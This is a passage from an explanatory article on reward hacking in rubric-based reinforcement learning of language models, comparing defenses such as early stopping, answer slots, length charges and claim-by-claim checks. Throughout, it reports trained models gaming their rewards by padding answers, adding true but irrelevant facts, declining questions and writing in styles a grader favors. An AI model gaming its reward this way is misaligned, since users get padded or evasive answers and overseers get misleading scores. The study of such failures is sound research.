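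The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 74.0% for rubrics refined by Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When they trained three policies, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

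Seven attacks are few compared with the 80 answers per prompt in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, although an attacker that can read the rubric should find loopholes faster than a policy that can't. The definition of a successful attack is a bigger limitation for shotgun answers, because the attacker has to get full marks, whereas a policy only has to outscore its group. After training, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy still met fewer than half of the presence-based criteria by weight, so its padded answers would not have counted as successful attacks, even though the reward encouraged them.

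### Knowing when to stop

Since over-optimization sets in gradually, a developer could stop training when performance peaks. In the science runs with Qwen3-8B, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, while the policy trained with half its criteria left out averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600. Stopping at the peak would therefore have worked better than dropout, but the peak is hard to identify. The training reward can't be used to find it because it keeps rising, and frequent checks by leading models are expensive.

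Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no outside judge. It compares the policy's answers to a question with and without access to the rubric.

1. Give the policy a question together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds the words of those answers when it can see the rubric. The measure is the average log-probability per token.
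3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the policy sees only the question.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and repeat for 300 questions.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, and each token is typically about 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric. The comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. In the medical run with the weak grader they did, and their panel rewards stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout.

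In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run can easily correlate this highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader, both peaked in mid-training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end.

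Stopping there helped modestly. In medical runs with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing it by the training reward. A developer would gain more in a run with a steeper decline, like the one Yang and colleagues recorded in science.

The signal also depends on the rubric being right, because its target is the answer the policy would write if it could see the rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, the target will be padded too. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training, even though judges who didn't use the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

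## Caps, length charges and claim-by-claim checks

Stopping training early limits how much padding a model learns, but until then most extra sentences don't lower the reward. A trainer can discourage them by limiting the number of answers, deducting reward for length or checking each claim. Code can count answers and characters, but checking claims requires a grader with access to reliable sources.

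### Answer slots and other caps

A developer can use the output format to set the number of answers when the question doesn't specify one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three diagnoses for each patient description, each in its own numbered tags. A program extracts the diagnoses and compares them with a list of plausible ones. The reward is the number of exact matches, and a separate format reward discourages repeats.

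A fixed number of slots limits how many answers the model can give, as time does in an exam. Suppose exactly one diagnosis is right, and the model gives tuberculosis a 40% chance, pneumonia 30%, bronchitis 20% and asthma 5%. Filling three slots with the most likely diagnoses earns 0.9 on average. Including asthma means dropping one of them, and if that is bronchitis, the average falls to 0.75.

Within the limit, nothing discourages guessing. With two slots, the candidate who is torn 60/40 between two answers fills both and always earns the point, so the limit has to match the number of answers the user wants. Puri and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence in each answer and loses up to a third of a point per slot for poor calibration. If the model honestly states confidence p, a slot earns

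p − p(1 − p)/3

on average, which is positive for any p above zero. Even a 5% guess is worth including, although the reader can at least see that the model gives it only 5%.

Training a model to give three diagnoses made its first diagnosis less accurate. Its sets of three contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for sets made by sampling a single-answer model three times. But its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. On trivia questions with some of the background text removed, the first answer was right 19% of the time under both kinds of training.

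A trainer also has to decide how to handle a fourth answer. The grading program could apply the first-n rule and read only the first three answers, or it could be stricter and give the whole response zero, as the Canadian exam does for a seventh step.

Suppose eight responses have equally good first three answers, and four of them list three more. If the program ignores the surplus answers, all eight responses earn the same reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages longer lists. If it rejects the longer lists, they get an advantage of −1 and the shorter ones get +1. However, a model that usually lists six answers when training starts may earn zero on every response and so learn nothing. A trainer could ignore surplus answers at first, then reject longer lists once shorter ones are common.

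Sometimes a developer wants a shotgun answer. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) trains models to write sets of three varied solutions because a search program will later test them and keep the best. The method draws random weightings of the scoring criteria and, for each weighting, counts only the best of the three answers. The search program discards code that fails its tests before anyone uses it, but no program removes the bad advice from an answer that a parent reads about a fever.

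#### Several answers in one slot

Slots limit the number of answers only if each one holds a single answer. A model could write "tuberculosis or pneumonia" in the first slot, or "respiratory infection", which covers both. Exact matching gives no credit to either response, so the diagnosis experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to fit several answers into one slot.

Exact matching also rejects "TB" when the list contains only "Tuberculosis". The scoring key in *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* lists synonyms to avoid this, such as "low placenta" for placenta previa, and a program could do the same. If a developer instead uses a language model to judge whether a slot names the right diagnosis, "tuberculosis or pneumonia" may pass, so three slots could hold six answers. A character limit on each slot would stop long lists but not broad terms.

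An automated check can also count two answers as different too easily. In their programming tasks, Puri and colleagues count solutions as distinct if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differ. They show three solutions to a problem that asks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate values they store. These two would count as distinct even though they use the same method.

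#### Diagnoses and advice

A fixed number of answer slots suits diagnoses and final answers because each is a name or a number that a program can compare with a list. Advice about a fever is harder to divide into slots, since each of three slots could hold a paragraph. A character limit avoids the need to define what counts as one item, but halving the response limit barely improved appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

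A slot could still help with the main decision. The format could require an opening line that picks one of four options: going to hospital now, seeing a doctor today, watching the baby at home or asking for more information. A program could compare the choice with a doctor's, and the model could not earn credit for two incompatible recommendations. The explanation underneath would need some other defense.

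### Length charges

Evaluators penalized long machine-generated answers well before rubric rewards existed. In 2003, the question-answering track of TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST, included open questions such as who a particular person was. Assessors listed the facts a good answer might contain and marked some as vital. Counting every fact in an answer had proved too difficult, so the organizers estimated precision from the answer's length.

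Each credited fact, vital or not, brought an allowance of 100 characters, excluding spaces. Precision, P, was 1 for an answer within its allowance, and the allowance divided by the length for a longer one. Recall, R, was the share of vital facts that the answer contained. The score combined them as

26PR/(25P + R),

which gives recall much more weight than precision.

Suppose there are five vital facts. An answer that gives four of them in 400 characters has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, and scores 0.81. An answer that takes 2,000 characters to give all five has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.90. Writing five times as much to find one more fact raises the score. If the formula weighted precision and recall equally, the scores would be 0.89 and 0.40. A length charge deters padding only if it is large enough compared with the credit for finding another item.

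TREC's length allowance grew with the number of credited facts, so an answer could be long without penalty if it contained enough of them. A fact that was acceptable but not vital added to the allowance without raising recall, so it was roughly neutral, like material that AQA's mark schemes tell examiners to ignore.

#### The HealthBench adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a simpler charge that depends only on length. It applies to HealthBench and to HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' conversations with chatbots:

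adjusted score = raw score − c × (characters − 2,000)/500.

On a 100-point scale, c is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters receive a bonus at the same rate. c is only 0.20 for HealthBench's consensus criteria, the doctors' criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used to measure appropriateness. Scores on these criteria are already around 95, so extra text can't add much.

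The table shows how the adjustment changes the HealthBench scores.

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest length-adjusted score. On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 because its answers average 3,818 characters. Its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.7.

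OpenAI set the length penalty rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. The penalty therefore resembles the standard deduction for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams, which cancels the average gain from blind guessing but still lets informed guessing raise the expected score. Extra text raises the score only if it earns more points per character than usual. A policy in training would learn to write such text, so a rate measured on existing models may be too low.

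#### When the charge removes padding, and when it removes a warning

The system card applies the adjustment to published scores, but a trainer could subtract the same charge from a reward. Suppose a reply about a baby's fever includes this sentence: "Keep her vaccinations up to date, and make sure everyone washes their hands." It has about 80 characters, so the charge at HealthBench's rate is 0.48 points. If the sentence has a 5% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points, it gains 0.25 points on average without the charge but loses 0.23 with it. The charge therefore removes the incentive for this kind of padding.

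Another sentence of about 80 characters is "Do not give her ibuprofen if she has chickenpox: it can cause a serious reaction." Few babies with a fever have chickenpox, and the person or model writing the rubric may not think of it. If one rubric in 20 gives 5 points for the warning, including it also loses 0.23 points on average. The charge discourages both sentences equally, although the warning could prevent serious harm.

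Group comparison can make this worse. Suppose eight answers have the same rubric score, and four of them include the chickenpox warning. The charge lowers those four answers' rewards by 0.48 points. After the trainer divides by the standard deviation, their advantage is −1 and the others' is +1. A charge one hundredth as large would give the same result. On prompts where the rubric rewards the warning, the signs reverse. If the answers in each group are otherwise equally good, training discourages the warning unless more than half of the rubrics reward it.

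In practice, other differences between the answers dilute this effect. A trainer can also avoid it by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, or reduce it by penalizing length only above a threshold. OpenAI's formula has no such threshold, because its bonus for short answers shrinks with every added character. Taken literally, the formula would raise an empty answer's HealthBench score from zero to about 12 points.

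Some training rewards treat length as one component among several. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a factual checklist, a format reward and a score for general quality. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model judge the amount of detail instead of counting characters. A sufficient answer with no extra details gets 1, an answer with some relevant additions gets 0.5, and a rich, comprehensive one gets 0. This scale is almost the opposite of a rubric that rewards coverage. An answer could include the chickenpox warning without losing points, but only if the judge considers the warning part of a sufficient answer.

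### Rewarding the share of claims that are true

Checking claims lets a trainer charge for false statements and leave true ones alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use VeriScore, an automatic method in which a language model splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and decides whether the evidence supports it. With T claims, of which F are supported, their reward is

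F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer sets the weights λ and μ.

If the trainer uses only the first term, adding a claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected reward when

p > F/(T + 1).

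An answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 therefore gains from another claim only if that claim is more than 71% likely to be supported. If all 40 claims are supported, the threshold rises to 98%. This discourages doubtful claims, but a safe, obvious statement always clears the threshold, even if it doesn't answer the question.

Giving weight to detail lowers the threshold. With λ at 0.1, adding a claim to the answer with 29 supported claims raises its expected score if the claim is more than 62% likely to be supported.

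#### True but irrelevant facts

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
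| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the most precise answers but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the model had raised its precision and detail scores by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law that the question hadn't asked for.

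The preference term largely fixed the problem. With precision and preference together, the model made about half as many unsupported claims as before training and 23% more supported ones, and GPT-4o picked its answers slightly more than half the time. But when the researchers gave detail ten times as much weight, that rate fell below 50% again.

The method requires a lot of computing power. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, and running the checks in parallel on 32 high-end GPUs cut this to under five seconds. No humans checked the results, partly because expert verification costs about $4 per long answer. The final evaluation used different models from the training reward but split and checked claims in much the same way, so it may miss some of the same problems.

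### Giving nothing if any claim is false

A model's claims can become more accurate while its answers contain errors almost as often. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error because they tended to make more claims.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward for the whole answer, which is 1 if a grader finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A single error cancels every correct claim in the answer, whereas under AQA's "right + wrong = wrong" rule it cancels one correct response.

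Suppose each claim is independently 95% likely to be right and the grader makes no mistakes. An answer with 10 claims gets them all right and earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with 28 claims does so 24% of the time. Adding a claim with probability p of being right multiplies the expected reward by p, so it can never increase it. The expected loss from errors therefore grows with the number of claims, whereas a single yes-or-no deduction for errors takes away the same number of points however much else the answer contains.

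A blank answer contains no errors, so it earns the full reward. Because this reward gives no credit for content, something else has to stop the model from giving blank answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to keep the model close to the starting model, which already gives full answers.

#### Shorter answers with fewer errors

After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 13.6 claims per answer on requests for biographies, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. An exam board hopes for the same effect when it deducts marks for wrong answers.

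The training had little effect on general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate went from 54.7% to 53.9%. With VeriScore as the reward instead, the win rate fell to 42.2% and the model tended to write vaguer text. But that comparison may be unfair to claim-by-claim rewards, because the VeriScore reward apparently lacked the preference term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed to keep answers relevant.

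Training on an ordinary grader's ratings of overall quality, from 0 to 10, raised the average share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, whereas training on the binary reward lowered it to 37.5%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1.

#### Silence and evasion

After training, the model declined to answer short questions much more often. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, it declined 55.2%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This reward gives as much for declining as for a correct answer, so by the earlier formula the model should answer only when it is certain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.1 for declining and 1 for a correct answer, so the confidence needed to answer is only 10%.

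The model seems to have kept its knowledge. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. That suggests the KL penalty prevented the worst outcome. In a test with a weaker penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 fixed this. But the researchers also list 0.001 for their main run with the 8-billion-parameter model, where answers stayed informative, so the safe setting may depend on the model.

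Under the strict rule, a single false alarm also loses the reward. If the grader wrongly objects to 1% of true claims, an answer with 28 true claims loses the reward about a quarter of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by having the grader check only for contradictions, so a claim passes if the retrieved pages don't mention it. This also helps the model learn, because fewer groups contain only zeros. But a false claim about something obscure can pass.

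Softer versions of the reward led to familiar problems again. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that didn't contradict the evidence, the model added true but less relevant statements. When they used the grader's factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the grader rated higher.

### What each defense catches and what it costs

The table compares the four rules on the kinds of extra material in the fever example, assuming the length charge is added to an ordinary rubric reward with only positive criteria.

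| | Fixed slots | Length charge | Share of true claims, with preference term | Nothing if any claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer needs | Code, and a list of accepted answers | Code, in addition to the rubric grader | A grader that checks every claim against evidence and compares whole answers | A grader that finds any contradiction with the evidence |
| Wrong material | Takes up a slot | Costs the same as any other text | Lowers the score | Removes the reward |
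| Contradictory material | Takes up two slots | Costs the same as any other text | Lowers the score if the evidence rules out one statement | Removes the reward if the evidence rules out one statement |
| Neutral material | Earns nothing | Costs the same as any other text | May make the answer less preferred | No effect |
| Correct but unrequested material | Earns nothing unless it is on the list | Costs the same as any other text | Raises precision, but may make the answer less preferred | No effect |
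| Useful content at risk | Correct answers beyond the limit | Warnings that few rubrics mention | Advice that is likely but uncertain | Any advice the model is not sure of |

Claim checks are weaker on advice than the table suggests. A web page can confirm that ibuprofen is risky for a child with chickenpox, but "Go to hospital now" is a recommendation, and whether it is right depends on the baby's condition. A claim checker may skip that sentence because it finds no factual claim to compare with its evidence. It may also skip a conflicting recommendation in the same answer to wait until Monday.

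All of these rules except fixed slots can also favor a reply that leaves out the main decision. A reply that tells the parent to offer fluids and dress the baby lightly, but never mentions hospital, may contain no false claims, and OpenAI's formula gives it a bonus for brevity. The trainer still needs a criterion for the decision, weighted heavily enough that the model can't score higher by leaving the decision out.
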